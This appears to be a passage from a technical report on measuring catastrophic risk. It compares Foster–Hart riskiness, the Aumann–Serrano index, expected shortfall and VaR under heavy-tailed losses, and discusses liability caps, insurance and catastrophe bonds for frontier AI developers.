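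Like ES, R is positively homogeneous and subadditive. Subadditivity means that two gambles g and h together never require more wealth than R(g) + R(h). If one person with wealth R(g) takes g, another with wealth R(h) takes h, and they pool their wealth and gambles, the pooled growth factor is a weighted average of the two separate ones. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected logarithm of this average is at least the weighted average of the two expected logarithms, which is zero because each person holds exactly the critical wealth. The pooled wealth is therefore enough, even if the gambles are not independent.

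Diluting g, by making it less likely to take place, does not change R. Suppose a coin toss decides whether g takes place, and otherwise nothing happens. At every wealth, the expected logarithm of the diluted gamble is half that of g, so it reaches zero at the same wealth. R is also unchanged if g takes place with a probability of one in a million.

R satisfies every coherence axiom except translation invariance, which requires that adding a dollar to every outcome lower R by exactly one dollar. Adding a dollar to both outcomes of the $120/$100 gamble makes it an even chance of gaining $121 or losing $99, and R falls from $600 to $544.50. The extra dollar raises the mean from $10 to $11, which makes wealth grow faster every time someone takes the gamble, whereas a dollar of existing wealth arrives only once. Translation invariance suits a regulator who asks how much cash to add to a position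 today. Foster and Hart ask how rich the holder must already be, so they have no reason to treat a payment attached to the gamble like wealth the holder has anyway.

### Four axioms for a wealth requirement

The bankruptcy theorem is one way to arrive at R. Foster and Hart (2013), in *A wealth-requirement axiomatization of riskiness*, reach it without mentioning bankruptcy. They ask what conditions any rule Q should satisfy if Q(g) is the minimum wealth for engaging in a risky activity, such as drilling for oil under a licence. They propose four:

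- Distribution: Q depends only on the outcomes and their probabilities.
- Scaling: multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies Q by the same number.
- Monotonicity: if g never does worse than h and sometimes does better, g has a strictly lower Q.
- Compound gamble: if the holder will always have exactly the required wealth for whatever gamble comes next, adding those later gambles does not change the original requirement.

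To illustrate the last axiom, suppose g gains $200 or loses $100, and requires $500. A holder with $500 will have either $700 or $400 afterwards. The holder then takes a second gamble, either one that requires exactly $700 after the gain or one that requires exactly $400 after the loss. Under the axiom, the two-stage gamble also requires $500.

Foster and Hart defend the axioms partly as protection against manipulation. If the requirement for half of a gamble were less than half the requirement for the whole, a firm could lower its total by splitting the gamble between two subsidiaries. The scaling axiom rules this out, and the compound gamble axiom stops a firm from changing its requirement by describing one gamble as two stages.

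A family of rules satisfies the four axioms. Each rule gives the wealth at which a person with constant relative risk aversion would be indifferent to the gamble. Such a person makes the same choice if the gamble and their wealth both double, and a number γ measures the strength of their aversion. The axioms allow any γ of 1 or more. Foster–Hart riskiness, R, is the smallest wealth requirement in the family, because the requirement rises with γ for every gamble and R is the case γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility.

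A more cautious regulator could choose a higher γ without breaking any axiom. At γ = 2, the requirement for an even chance of gaining a or losing b is exactly twice R, or $1,200 for the $120/$100 gamble. This is also the wealth at which taking the gamble makes wealth grow fastest, a benchmark investors call the Kelly criterion.

The choice of γ can affect the ranking of gambles as well as the wealth they require. Hart considers a small gamble, with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10, and a large one, with a two-thirds chance of gaining 50 and a one-third chance of losing 20. At γ = 1, the small gamble requires wealth of 20 and the large one about 22. At γ = 2, the figures are 40 and 37.5, so the large gamble becomes less risky than the small one. The four axioms alone therefore do not determine which is riskier. Foster and Hart's measure takes the lowest requirement in the family,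 which is reasonable for a minimum standard, but the axioms do not require it.

### The Aumann–Serrano index

A year before Foster and Hart published their measure, Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano published another in the *Journal of Political Economy*. In *An Economic Index of Riskiness* (2006), an earlier version of that article, they point out that economists had a standard measure of how averse a person is to risk but none of the risk itself. They compare this to talking about who feels cold without defining temperature.

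Their index uses people with constant absolute risk aversion, whose decision about a gamble does not depend on their wealth. The strength of this aversion is a number α. For every gamble there is exactly one α at which such a person is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and the Aumann–Serrano index is 1/α. It solves

E[exp(−g/R_AS)] = 1

A riskier gamble is one that only people with a lower α would accept, so it has a higher index.

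Aumann and Serrano derive the index from two axioms, homogeneity and duality. Suppose Bob is less risk-averse than Alice, meaning that whatever his wealth, he accepts every gamble that she would accept at some wealth, but not the other way round. If Alice accepts a gamble, duality requires Bob to accept every gamble with a lower index. Any measure that satisfies both axioms is a constant multiple of R_AS.

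For a normally distributed gamble, the index is half the variance divided by the mean. Aumann and Serrano offer a benchmark for interpreting the index. A gamble with about a 37% chance of losing $1 million, and otherwise a very large gain, has an index of about $1 million.

The index shares many properties with R. It strictly respects both dominance orders and does not change with dilution. It is also subadditive, according to the abstract of *An economic index of riskiness* (2008). For the two even-chance gambles above, it gives almost the same figures as R, about $602 for $120/$100 and about $2,100 for $105/$100.

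The two measures diverge when a large loss is rare. Aumann and Serrano consider someone who can pay $100 to insure against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $20,000. Compared with buying the policy, going uninsured gains $100 with a probability of 99.9% and loses $19,900 with a probability of 0.1%. The Aumann–Serrano equation gives an index of about $7,490 for this gamble. The 2006 version gives $2,750, which does not solve the equation. R is about $20,040, just above the largest loss. Although the Aumann–Serrano index is also in dollars, it is not the reserve someone needs to take the gamble, because $7,490 would not cover the loss.

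In their 2013 paper, Foster and Hart trace the difference to the compound gamble axiom, which lets the result of the first gamble change how much wealth is available for the second. If we instead require the second gamble to have the same Q as the first, whatever the first one's result, the four axioms give the Aumann–Serrano index up to a constant multiple. The index is also a limit of the constant-relative-risk-aversion family, since the wealth requirement for γ, divided by γ, approaches R_AS as γ grows and the gambler becomes more cautious. This explains why the index, like γ = 2 and unlike R, ranks the small gamble in Hart's pair as riskier than the large one, at 20.8 against 19.1.

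### How Hart completes stochastic dominance

R and the Aumann–Serrano index rank pairs of gambles that dominance leaves unranked. Hart tries to show that these additional rankings, like dominance itself, follow from agreement among risk-averse people.

Hart first compares gambles by when people refuse them, since it hardly matters which of two gambles someone dislikes more if they would refuse both. He counts g as less risky than h if everyone who refuses g, at any wealth, also refuses h at that wealth. This ranks more pairs than second-order dominance does. For example, a gamble is always less risky than the same gamble with every outcome doubled, but dominance cannot rank the two because the doubled gamble has a higher mean. Many pairs remain unranked, including Hart's small and large gambles. A person with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 21 accepts the small one and refuses the large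 one, while a person with γ = 2 and a wealth of 39 does the opposite.

Hart's second step is to count only refusals that hold across the board, and there are two ways to do this:

- A person refuses the gamble at every level of wealth. If everyone who refuses g in this way also refuses h in this way, g is less risky. This order ranks every pair of gambles, and it matches the Aumann–Serrano index.
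- Everyone refuses the gamble at a given level of wealth. If h also meets universal refusal at every wealth where g does, g is less risky. This order ranks every pair too, and it matches R.

The second result follows from three conditions that Hart places on the people he considers. They become more willing to accept a given gamble as they grow richer, they become less willing when the gamble and their wealth grow in proportion, and they refuse any given gamble at some level of wealth. These conditions imply that everyone's relative risk aversion is at least 1. Someone with logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of exactly 1, so nobody in the group accepts a gamble that this person would refuse at the same wealth. The whole group therefore refuses a gamble exactly when the person with logarithmic utility does, which is at any wealth up to R.

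Whether the order yields R depends on who belongs to the group. A person whose utility is the square root of wealth accepts an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 1 at any wealth that can cover the loss. If the group included such people, there would be no wealth at which everybody refused that gamble, and the order would no longer yield R. Hart excludes them because they accept too many risks for their choices to be a good guide to riskiness, and notes that a relative risk aversion of 1 or more seems consistent with observed behaviour. The restriction is defensible, but second-order dominance does not need it.

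### Riskiness and choice

Investors often weigh average gain against risk. Critics object that using R or the Aumann–Serrano index to measure that risk can conflict with expected-utility theory and can lead to a portfolio that isn't the best one even for the people in Hart's group.

The $120/$100 gamble has a mean of $10, and so does a second gamble with a 99% chance of gaining $20 and a 1% chance of losing $980. R is $600 for the first and about $1,230 for the second, and the second is also riskier by the Aumann–Serrano index. Anyone who judged gambles by their mean and either measure would choose the first. But a person with logarithmic utility and $10,000 prefers the second, even though R comes from logarithmic utility. Neither gamble could ruin this person, so the overall spread of outcomes matters more to them than the largest loss, and the second gamble has the smaller standard deviation,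 about $99 against $110.

Hart's approach answers this objection because it compares gambles by when people refuse them, and the person with $10,000 would accept both. Aumann and Serrano likewise say that a less risky gamble need not be more desirable. This answer seems good enough for a disclosure rule, since a published risk figure does not have to guide readers' choices. It would be a poor answer for a fund manager building a portfolio by minimising R.

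A second, stronger objection is that Hart's argument relies on people maximising expected utility. If they do not, a measure with the behavioural properties he asks for may not exist. First-order dominance does not depend on expected utility, so the rankings R shares with it have stronger support than R's other rankings.

Forecasts of R are also harder to check. *Cryptocurrency portfolio optimization with multivariate normal tempered stable processes and Foster-Hart risk* (2020) tests its forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall against later returns, but notes that nobody had established a way to test forecasts of R like this.

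### Catastrophes have no gains

A catastrophic loss, as a developer would have to report it, has only bad outcomes, so its mean is negative and it is not a gamble in Foster and Hart's sense. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the expected logarithm of a growth factor is always below the logarithm of the expected factor. If the mean of g is zero or negative, the expected factor is at most 1, so the average growth rate is negative at every level of wealth. No finite R exists, and the Aumann–Serrano equation has no positive solution either, even if the loss is small and has an upper limit.

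To publish a finite R, a developer would have to include gains from the model as well as losses. The next table shows the result for a hypothetical loss of $100 billion.

| Chance of losing $100 billion | Gain otherwise | Mean | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $134 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $8.9 billion | $100.01 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $9.89 billion | just over $100 billion |
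| 1% | $2 billion | $0.98 billion | $127 billion |
| 1% | $1.1 billion | $0.089 billion | about $635 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | −$0.01 billion | none |

The danger is identical in the four rows with a 1% chance of loss, but R ranges from about $100 billion to having no finite value. A developer could lower its reported risk by forecasting higher revenue. This makes R a poor disclosure measure, since a disclosed risk figure should cover only the losses.

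It is also unclear whose gains and whose wealth should count. R is defined for one person who receives the gains and bears the losses. With a frontier model, the developer receives much of the gain, but limited liability leaves most of a very large loss with other people. If the harm is measured in deaths, there may be no gain in the same unit to set against it.

A further problem is that R can be insensitive to the chance of a loss. In the first three rows of the table, cutting that chance from 5% to 1% lowers R by about a quarter, but cutting it again to 0.1% hardly changes R, because R cannot fall below the largest loss. Dilution does not change R at all, so if one developer has a 10% chance of releasing a model next year and another has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing an identical one, their yearly gambles have the same R.

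Aumann and Serrano defend this property by arguing that anyone who maximises expected utility accepts the diluted gamble exactly when they accept the original. They are right, so a rule for accepting or refusing gambles can ignore dilution. But people affected by someone else's decision cannot refuse the gamble, and they will want to know whether the chance of a $100 billion loss this year is one in ten or one in ten million.

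## What happens to each measure when losses have no upper limit?

Foster–Hart riskiness, R, is infinite whenever a loss has no maximum, however unlikely the largest losses are. The Aumann–Serrano index, standard deviation and expected shortfall can stay finite for unbounded losses, but each becomes infinite if the tail is heavy enough. VaR and exceedance probabilities are always finite.

### Rare losses and R

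Gains are positive in this part, as in the previous section.

R always exceeds the largest possible loss, so Foster and Hart accept that R is infinite for a gamble with no largest loss. Suppose a gamble has normally distributed outcomes with a mean gain of $10 and a standard deviation of $100. The chance of losing more than $1,000 is about 3 in a trillion trillion, but at every level of wealth there is some chance of losing all of it in a single gamble. In Foster and Hart's setting, later offers can grow with the person's wealth, which keeps that chance from shrinking, so the person eventually loses everything.

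Bounded gambles show how this happens to R. The even chance of gaining $120 or losing $100 has an R of $600. We can add a small chance of losing $10,000 to this gamble by reducing the probabilities of the other two outcomes equally.

| Chance of losing $10,000 | Mean gain | R |
|---|---|---|
| none | $10 | $600 |
| 1 in 2,000 | about $5 | about $13,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about $9 | $10,000.84 |
| 1 in 1 million | $9.99 | just over $10,000 |

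As the added chance shrinks to zero, the gamble becomes almost indistinguishable from the original, but R approaches $10,000, not $600. In general, when a sequence of gambles approaches a limit, R approaches the R of the limiting gamble or the limit of the largest losses, whichever is higher (Foster and Hart's continuity result).

The jump comes from the logarithm in the definition of R. For someone with about $10,000, the two ordinary outcomes make wealth grow by an average of 0.094% per gamble. R is the wealth at which the rare loss exactly cancels this growth. If that loss has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the logarithm of the fraction of wealth it leaves has to be about −9.4, so it must leave the person with only 84 cents. A rarer loss has to leave even less, which pushes R closer to $10,000. If the rare loss is $1 million, R tends to $1 million as the loss becomes rarer. When losses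 have no upper limit, there is always a larger possible loss, so R is infinite.

Foster and Hart defend the jump by arguing that an event with any positive probability will eventually occur. This is correct for a person who faces endless gambles and wants never to go bankrupt, but it is much less convincing for a report on a single year. A loss with a yearly probability of one in a million takes a million years on average to occur, and readers will want to distinguish it from a loss with a yearly probability of one in ten.

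The objection is that R is then little more than the worst case somebody assumed. An analyst who assumes a worst case of $10,000 gets an R of about $10,000, and one who assumes $1 million gets about $1 million, even if both think the worst case is extremely unlikely. In *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, Delbaen (2000) considers using the largest loss as a capital requirement and remarks that this would stop all financial and insurance activity.

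### Gambles with a continuous range of outcomes

Foster and Hart's definition of riskiness covers gambles with finitely many outcomes. In *The Foster-Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles*, Frank Riedel and Tobias Hellmann extend it to continuous distributions, some of which need a different definition.

Suppose every outcome between a loss of $100 and a gain of $200 is equally likely. At a wealth of exactly $100, the average growth rate is log 3 − 1, or about 0.099. The rate is also positive at every higher wealth, so the equation for R has no solution. This cannot happen with finitely many outcomes, because the largest loss then has a positive probability and the average growth rate falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches that loss. In the continuous gamble, a loss of exactly $100 has probability zero, and losses close to $100 are too unlikely to make the average negative.

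Riedel and Hellmann solve this by approximation. They divide the range into equal steps and round each outcome down to the start of its step, which produces an ordinary gamble with a finite R. R is about $283 with 4 steps, about $126 with 8 and about $106 with 16. As the number of steps grows, R approaches $100, the largest loss, and they define the riskiness of the continuous gamble as this limit. When the original equation has a solution, the procedure gives the same value. They also prove that the extended measure still prevents bankruptcy, without assuming, as Foster and Hart do, that every gamble is a scaled copy of one on a finite list.

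The preprint compares the continuous gamble with an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $100. It mistakenly gives the second gamble a riskiness of 2,000, but the formula gives 200 × 100 / (200 − 100) = $200. The comparison still holds with the correct figure. The two-outcome gamble needs twice as much wealth as the continuous one because it loses the full $100 half the time.

With the extension, R is no longer strictly monotonic, as it was for gambles with finitely many outcomes. The paper does not discuss this drawback at length. If all outcomes between a loss of $100 and a gain of b are equally likely, the riskiness is $100 for every b above about $172. A gamble that can gain up to $1,000 therefore has the same riskiness as one that can gain up to $200, although the first dominates the second.

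The riskiness is also infinite under the extended definition if losses have no upper limit, but unlimited gains cause no difficulty. One of Riedel and Hellmann's examples is a lognormal gain, which has no maximum, minus a fixed cost, which is the most the holder can lose. If the cost is $2.72 or less, the riskiness equals the cost. Above that, the riskiness is the solution to the equation, and it goes to infinity as the cost approaches about $20, where the mean net gain reaches zero.

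### The Aumann–Serrano index and ruin theory

The Aumann–Serrano index can be finite even when there is no largest loss. For the normal gamble with a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $100, the formula for normal gambles gives an index of 10,000/20 = $500, whereas R is infinite.

The index needs a finite exponential moment, meaning that the average of exp(−g/r) must be finite for some positive r. This average gives a loss of x a weight of exp(x/r), which doubles whenever the loss grows by another 0.69r. The probability of large losses must therefore fall at least exponentially for the average to be finite. A normal distribution meets this condition because its tail falls faster than exponentially.

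A Pareto tail falls too slowly for the average weight to be finite, whatever the tail index or the value of r. With α = 3, a minimum loss of $1 billion and an r of $1 trillion, the chance of losing more than $100 trillion is 1 in 10¹⁵, but a loss of that size has a weight of about 10⁴³. For larger losses, the weight rises faster than the probability falls. Everyone with constant absolute risk aversion therefore refuses the gamble, and the index is infinite. Lognormal losses also make the index infinite, even though their mean, variance and the averages of all higher powers are finite.

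Actuaries know this condition from ruin theory, which studies an insurer that starts with a reserve u, collects premiums and pays claims. The theory asks how likely the reserve is ever to fall below zero. Let g be the insurer's net gain in one period, and suppose that the periods are independent and alike. The adjustment coefficient κ is the positive solution of

E[exp(−κg)] = 1

This is the Aumann–Serrano equation with κ in place of 1/R_AS, so the index is the inverse of the adjustment coefficient. The coefficient matters to insurers because of Lundberg's inequality:

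P(ruin) ≤ exp(−κu) = exp(−u/R_AS)

The proof uses the average of exp(−κ × reserve), which the equation for κ keeps constant from one period to the next. This average starts at exp(−κu) and stays there even if we stop the process at ruin. The stopped quantity is at least 1 whenever ruin has happened, so the probability of ruin cannot exceed exp(−κu).

By Lundberg's inequality, an insurer whose reserve equals the index has at most a 37% chance of ruin. Adding 2.3 times the index to the reserve divides this bound by ten. If the insurer's net gain follows the normal distribution above, a reserve of about $2,300 keeps the chance of ruin to at most 1%, and about $3,450 keeps it to at most 0.1%. These reserves are finite, unlike R, because the insurer's gambles do not grow with its wealth and it tolerates a small chance of ruin.

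With Pareto claims there is no adjustment coefficient, and Lundberg's inequality no longer applies. Ruin theory then works with the probability of ruin directly. In the standard model, claims arrive at random at a constant average rate and premiums exceed the expected claims by a fraction θ. If the claims have a Pareto tail with a finite mean and the reserve is large,

P(ruin) ≈ (1/θ) × (expected excess of one claim over u) / (mean claim)

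The formula involves only one claim because, with heavy tails, ruin usually comes from a single enormous claim rather than a run of moderately bad ones. For α = 2, a minimum claim of $1 billion and premiums 20% above expected claims, the chance of ruin is roughly $2.5 billion divided by the reserve. The insurer therefore needs a reserve of about $250 billion to reduce the chance of ruin to 1%, and about $2.5 trillion to reduce it to 0.1%. In the normal case, going from 1% to 0.1% took only another $1,150, a 50% increase in the reserve. If the claims have an infinite mean, no premium is high enough to cover the expected claims, and the insurer is certain to be ruined eventually, whatever its reserve.

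### Pareto losses and the tail index

From here on, losses are positive again. The Pareto exceedance probability, P(L > x) = (m/x)^α, shows exactly when each of the remaining measures exists. Setting it equal to 1 − p and solving for x gives

VaR_p = m / (1 − p)^(1/α)

This is finite for every positive α. Averaging this over all levels above p gives

ES_p = VaR_p × α / (α − 1), for α above 1

When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite at every level, because the worst 5% of cases, the worst 1% and the worst 0.1% all include the same far end of the tail.

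Standard deviation depends on the average of L². This average is the area under a new curve, formed by multiplying the exceedance curve's height at each x by 2x. The new curve falls like x^(1−α), so the area is finite only when α is above 2. The next table gives the figures for a minimum loss of $1 billion.

| Tail index α | Standard deviation | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.87 billion | $4.6 billion | $7.0 billion |
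| 2 | infinite | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 1.5 | infinite | $21.5 billion | $64.6 billion |
| 1.1 | infinite | $65.8 billion | $724 billion |
| 1.01 | infinite | $95.5 billion | $9.65 trillion |
| 1 | infinite | $100 billion | infinite |
| 0.5 | infinite | $10 trillion | infinite |

ES becomes very sensitive to the tail index α as α falls towards 1, while VaR changes smoothly through that point. As α falls from 1.1 to 1.01, VaR rises by 45% and ES becomes 13 times larger. Few data sets could distinguish these two tail indices. Many published estimates of α for real catastrophes, such as cyber losses and nuclear accidents, are below 1, where ES is infinite.

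ES can be infinite however unlikely the catastrophe is. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-trillion yearly chance of causing a Pareto loss with α = 1, and otherwise causes no loss. Its ES is infinite at every level, and would still be infinite if the developer made the catastrophe a thousand times less likely or every possible loss a thousand times smaller. The 99% VaR has the opposite fault, since it is zero before and after either change.

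### Second-order dominance without a mean

The expected-excess test cannot separate two losses with infinite means, and neither can the risk-averse readers whose agreement second-order dominance requires. Each such reader has a badness function v that rises and curves upwards, so v lies above some rising straight line. When the mean loss is infinite, the average height of that line is infinite, and so is the average of v. Every risk-averse reader therefore gives all infinite-mean losses the same infinite score.

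Suppose two Pareto losses each have a minimum of $1 billion, one with α = 0.9 and the other with α = 0.5. The chance of losing more than $1 trillion is about 1 in 500 for the first and 1 in 32 for the second. The first is better under first-order dominance, but the two tie under second-order dominance, although a loss that is better in the first-order sense is normally better in the second-order sense too. A mean-preserving spread also no longer makes sense, because neither loss has a finite mean.

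If we count two infinite values as equal, each infinite-mean loss is at least as good as every other in the second-order sense. A measure that respects this order even weakly must then give all of them the same figure. It seems that a measure can distinguish between such losses only if, for them, it is not required to follow second-order dominance and only has to follow first-order dominance. A reader could still compare the two losses by average badness if v levelled off beyond some size, but that reader would not be risk-averse about the largest losses, and the levelling off would work much like a cap.

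### Why no coherent measure is always finite

A short argument shows that no coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of the loss (a "law-invariant" measure) stays finite when the mean is infinite. Replacing ES with another measure of this kind therefore does not solve the problem.

Suppose a position loses $100 if ticket 1 is drawn from 100 equally likely tickets. Other positions lose the same amount on ticket 2, ticket 3, and so on. These 100 losses all have the same distribution, so a law-invariant measure gives each of them the same figure, ρ. Someone who holds all 100 positions is certain to lose $100, and a coherent measure gives a certain loss of $100 a figure of 100. By subadditivity, this is at most 100ρ, so ρ is at least 1, the mean of the original loss. Shuffling the outcomes in this way works for any loss with finitely many equally likely outcomes. Such losses can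 approximate every bounded loss, so the figure for a bounded loss is never below its mean.

A loss with an infinite mean has a finite mean if it is capped at some level k. By monotonicity, the figure for the whole loss is at least the figure for the capped loss, which is at least the capped loss's mean. For a Pareto loss with α = 1 and a minimum of $1 billion, that mean is $7.9 billion when k is $1 trillion, and it grows by $2.3 billion with every tenfold increase in k. Because the capped mean grows without limit as k increases, the figure for the whole loss must be infinite.

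Delbaen proves, without assuming law-invariance, that no coherent measure gives a finite figure to every loss if the probability model is rich enough to contain a continuous random variable. If such a measure existed, we could derive from it a linear pricing rule, under which the price of a combination of losses is the sum of their separate prices and a certain loss of $1 has a price of $1. This rule would have to be continuous, meaning that a loss that is almost certainly zero has a price close to zero, however large it is in the remaining cases. But a certain loss of $1 is the average of a million possible losses of $1 million, exactly one of which occurs, each with a probability of one in a million. As we use more losses, each larger and rarer, their prices go to zero and so does the price of their average, which contradicts the price of $1.

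The later paper *Risk Measures for Non‐Integrable Random Variables* (Delbaen, 2009) shows that if a risk measure is finite for every loss in a collection, then every loss in the collection has a finite mean. The result assumes that the collection also includes every loss that is smaller in size than one of its members or has the same distribution as one. A risk measure that also covers Cauchy-distributed losses, whose tails fall at the same rate as a Pareto tail with α = 1, must therefore be infinite for some losses.

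VaR is exempt from these theorems only because it is not subadditive. Delbaen points out that it cannot be subadditive, since it is finite for every loss and satisfies the other three axioms. Any redefinition that keeps those properties would also fail to be subadditive.

Delbaen's solution is to let a coherent measure take the value plus infinity, which means that no amount of added capital would make the position acceptable. He compares such a position to a risk that nobody can insure. He excludes minus infinity because it would mean that a firm could withdraw any amount of money without endangering itself. Allowing plus infinity makes sense for a regulator who has to accept or reject a position. It helps much less in a report that compares developers, because every law-invariant coherent measure assigns plus infinity to all their infinite-mean losses.

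The theory works much better for losses with a finite mean. *The Canonical Model Space for Law-invariant Convex Risk Measures is L1* (Filipović and Svindland, 2008) proves that a law-invariant convex measure for bounded losses, if it meets a mild continuity condition, extends in exactly one way to all losses with a finite mean. Convex measures are a wider class than coherent ones because they need not be positively homogeneous. The proof sorts the outcomes of a loss into finitely many groups and replaces each outcome with its group's average. This averaging never raises the measured risk, which converges to that of the original loss as the groups become finer. If the mean were infinite, the group containing the far tail would have an infinite average and the method would fail.

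The extended figure can be infinite even when the mean loss is finite. Delbaen describes a coherent measure that raises every exceedance probability to a power between 0 and 1 before taking the area under the curve. With a power of one half, a 1% chance counts as 10% and a 0.01% chance counts as 1%. A Pareto loss with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1 billion has a mean of $3 billion. This measure is infinite for that loss because the adjusted curve falls as if α were 0.75.

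*Coherent risk measures and uniform integrability* (2024) shows that a law-invariant coherent measure avoids this problem exactly when its value for any non-negative loss is at most a fixed multiple of that loss's mean. The 99% ES meets this condition because it is at most 100 times the mean. No law-invariant coherent measure can therefore handle heavier tails than ES can.

### Where each measure fails

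R and the Aumann–Serrano index both require a gamble with a positive mean, so their entries in the table assume, wherever possible, that gains are large enough to make the mean positive.

| Measure | Bounded loss | Normal tail | Lognormal tail | Pareto, α above 2 | Pareto, α above 1 and up to 2 | Pareto, α of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | finite | finite | finite | finite | finite | finite |
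| VaR | finite | finite | finite | finite | finite | finite |
| Mean and ES | finite | finite | finite | finite | finite | infinite |
| Standard deviation | finite | finite | finite | finite | infinite | infinite |
| Aumann–Serrano index | finite | finite | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Foster–Hart riskiness (R) | finite | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

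## Does putting a cap on losses solve the problem?

A cap on losses makes every measure in the table above finite, although the two reserve measures also require large enough gains. How far these values can be trusted depends on the reason for the cap. Laws and contracts can limit what one party pays without limiting the harm. Physical limits, such as the number of people alive, cap the harm itself.

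### The firm's loss and everyone else's

A company can lose only what it owns. Under limited liability, its shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and victims cannot claim the rest of their losses from them. Foster and Hart remark that infinite riskiness may explain the need for this rule. No investor could be rich enough to safely stake their whole wealth on a venture with unbounded losses. With limited liability, the most investors can lose is their investment, and R depends on that maximum loss.

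Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and no insurance.

| Total damage | Developer's loss | Loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| $6 trillion | $50 billion | $5.95 trillion |

If each disaster has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the developer's own loss has the same distribution in both cases. The standard deviation, VaR and expected shortfall of that loss are therefore the same for both disasters. A safeguard that shrank the $6 trillion disaster to $60 billion would reduce other people's expected losses by $59.4 billion a year without reducing the developer's.

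### Making developers and insurers pay

Several proposals would make developers or their insurers bear more of a catastrophic loss. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as its model. Developers would be liable for catastrophes whether or not they were at fault, and victims could sue nobody else. The law would cap this liability and require developers to insure it.

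Bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, so a cap is less of a concession to them than it looks. Trout would set the cap well above their expected assets, so compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims. If developers were fully insured up to a $200 billion cap, victims of the $6 trillion disaster could recover $200 billion instead of $50 billion. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap far above $200 billion would probably reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. The paper gives no evidence for the $200 billion figure.

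Insurers probably could not cover such a sum. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that the market cannot currently insure extreme AI catastrophes, because insurers lack a stable record of damages and one event could exceed any single insurer's capital. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most AI harms seen so far, but that insurers are adding exclusions as losses mount. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think that insurers could offer businesses explicit AI coverage in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

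AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors put money into a separate legal entity and receive a yearly payment from the developer. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity pays out some or all of the money and the investors lose that amount. The article assumes that five developers each pay about $10 million a year, and that investors want 10–14% a year to accept an expected loss of 2%. Those payments would support $350–500 million of cover at first and perhaps $3–5 billion within years. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion, at least twice the initial cover.

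A bond's price could still be useful to readers of a risk report. The bond could be triggered, for example, when AI losses across the industry pass a stated amount. If that event always used up the whole fund, an expected loss of 2% would correspond to a 2% yearly chance of passing the amount. The price would then give an outside estimate of one exceedance probability, although it would be hard to separate that probability from the extra compensation investors demand. The price would not show how far losses might go beyond the trigger.

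For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest a combination of catastrophe bonds, special liability rules, a developer-owned mutual insurer, and government backstops. Each arrangement limits a different party's loss.

| Arrangement | Whose loss it limits | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Shareholders | Creditors and victims |
| Legal cap on liability | Developer | Victims or government |
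| Insurance policy limit | Insurer | Developer, then victims |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Developer, then victims |
| Government backstop | Insurers, and victims if it pays them | Taxpayers |

None of these directly limits the total harm, though insurance conditions might make a catastrophe less likely. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, make this point about the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law that caps nuclear operators' liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from nuclear disasters that only governments can reliably ensure full compensation once claims exceed what the private sector can pay.

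Even the total of all compensation claims may leave out much of the harm. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. Insurers did this with terrorism coverage after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A cap based on direct damage would exclude most of that loss in GDP.

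### Population as an upper limit

A catastrophe cannot kill more people than are alive, so world population is a very reliable cap on deaths. It also cannot destroy more than a year's world output in a year, but a cap on total lost output needs a time limit, because a collapse that lasts for decades can cost many times one year's output.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applies a population bound to 565 armed conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The deaths are rescaled to a world population of 7.2 billion. A direct fit gives a tail so heavy that the mean appears infinite, which is impossible for a number of deaths.

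Their method stretches the scale so that the upper bound moves to infinity. If a war kills Y people, the minimum size is m and the upper bound is H, the stretched value is

Z = m − H × log((H − Y) / (H − m))

A war with 73 million deaths, about the toll of the Second World War, has a Z of 73.4 million, so the stretching hardly changes the number. A war that killed half of humanity, 3.6 billion people, would have a Z of about 5 billion, and Z goes to infinity as deaths approach 7.2 billion. Because Z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can fit a heavy-tailed distribution to it by standard methods. They then convert the fitted distribution back into deaths, which gives a finite mean.

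In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) apply the same method to 72 epidemics and pandemics since 429 BC. They do not rescale the deaths in their main results.

| | Wars | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 7.2 billion | 7.7 billion |
| Smallest event in the fitted tail | 145,000 deaths | 200,000 deaths |
| Estimated tail index α | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Average recorded deaths in the tail | 17.7 million | 13.9 million |
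| Corrected mean | 36.9 million | 20.1 million |

The corrected means are higher because a heavy tail gives a substantial weight to events larger than any in the records.

With the published tail parameters, Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives about 30 million for wars and 57 million for pandemics, which does not exactly match these corrections. The size of each correction is therefore uncertain, but all these figures are well above the recorded averages.

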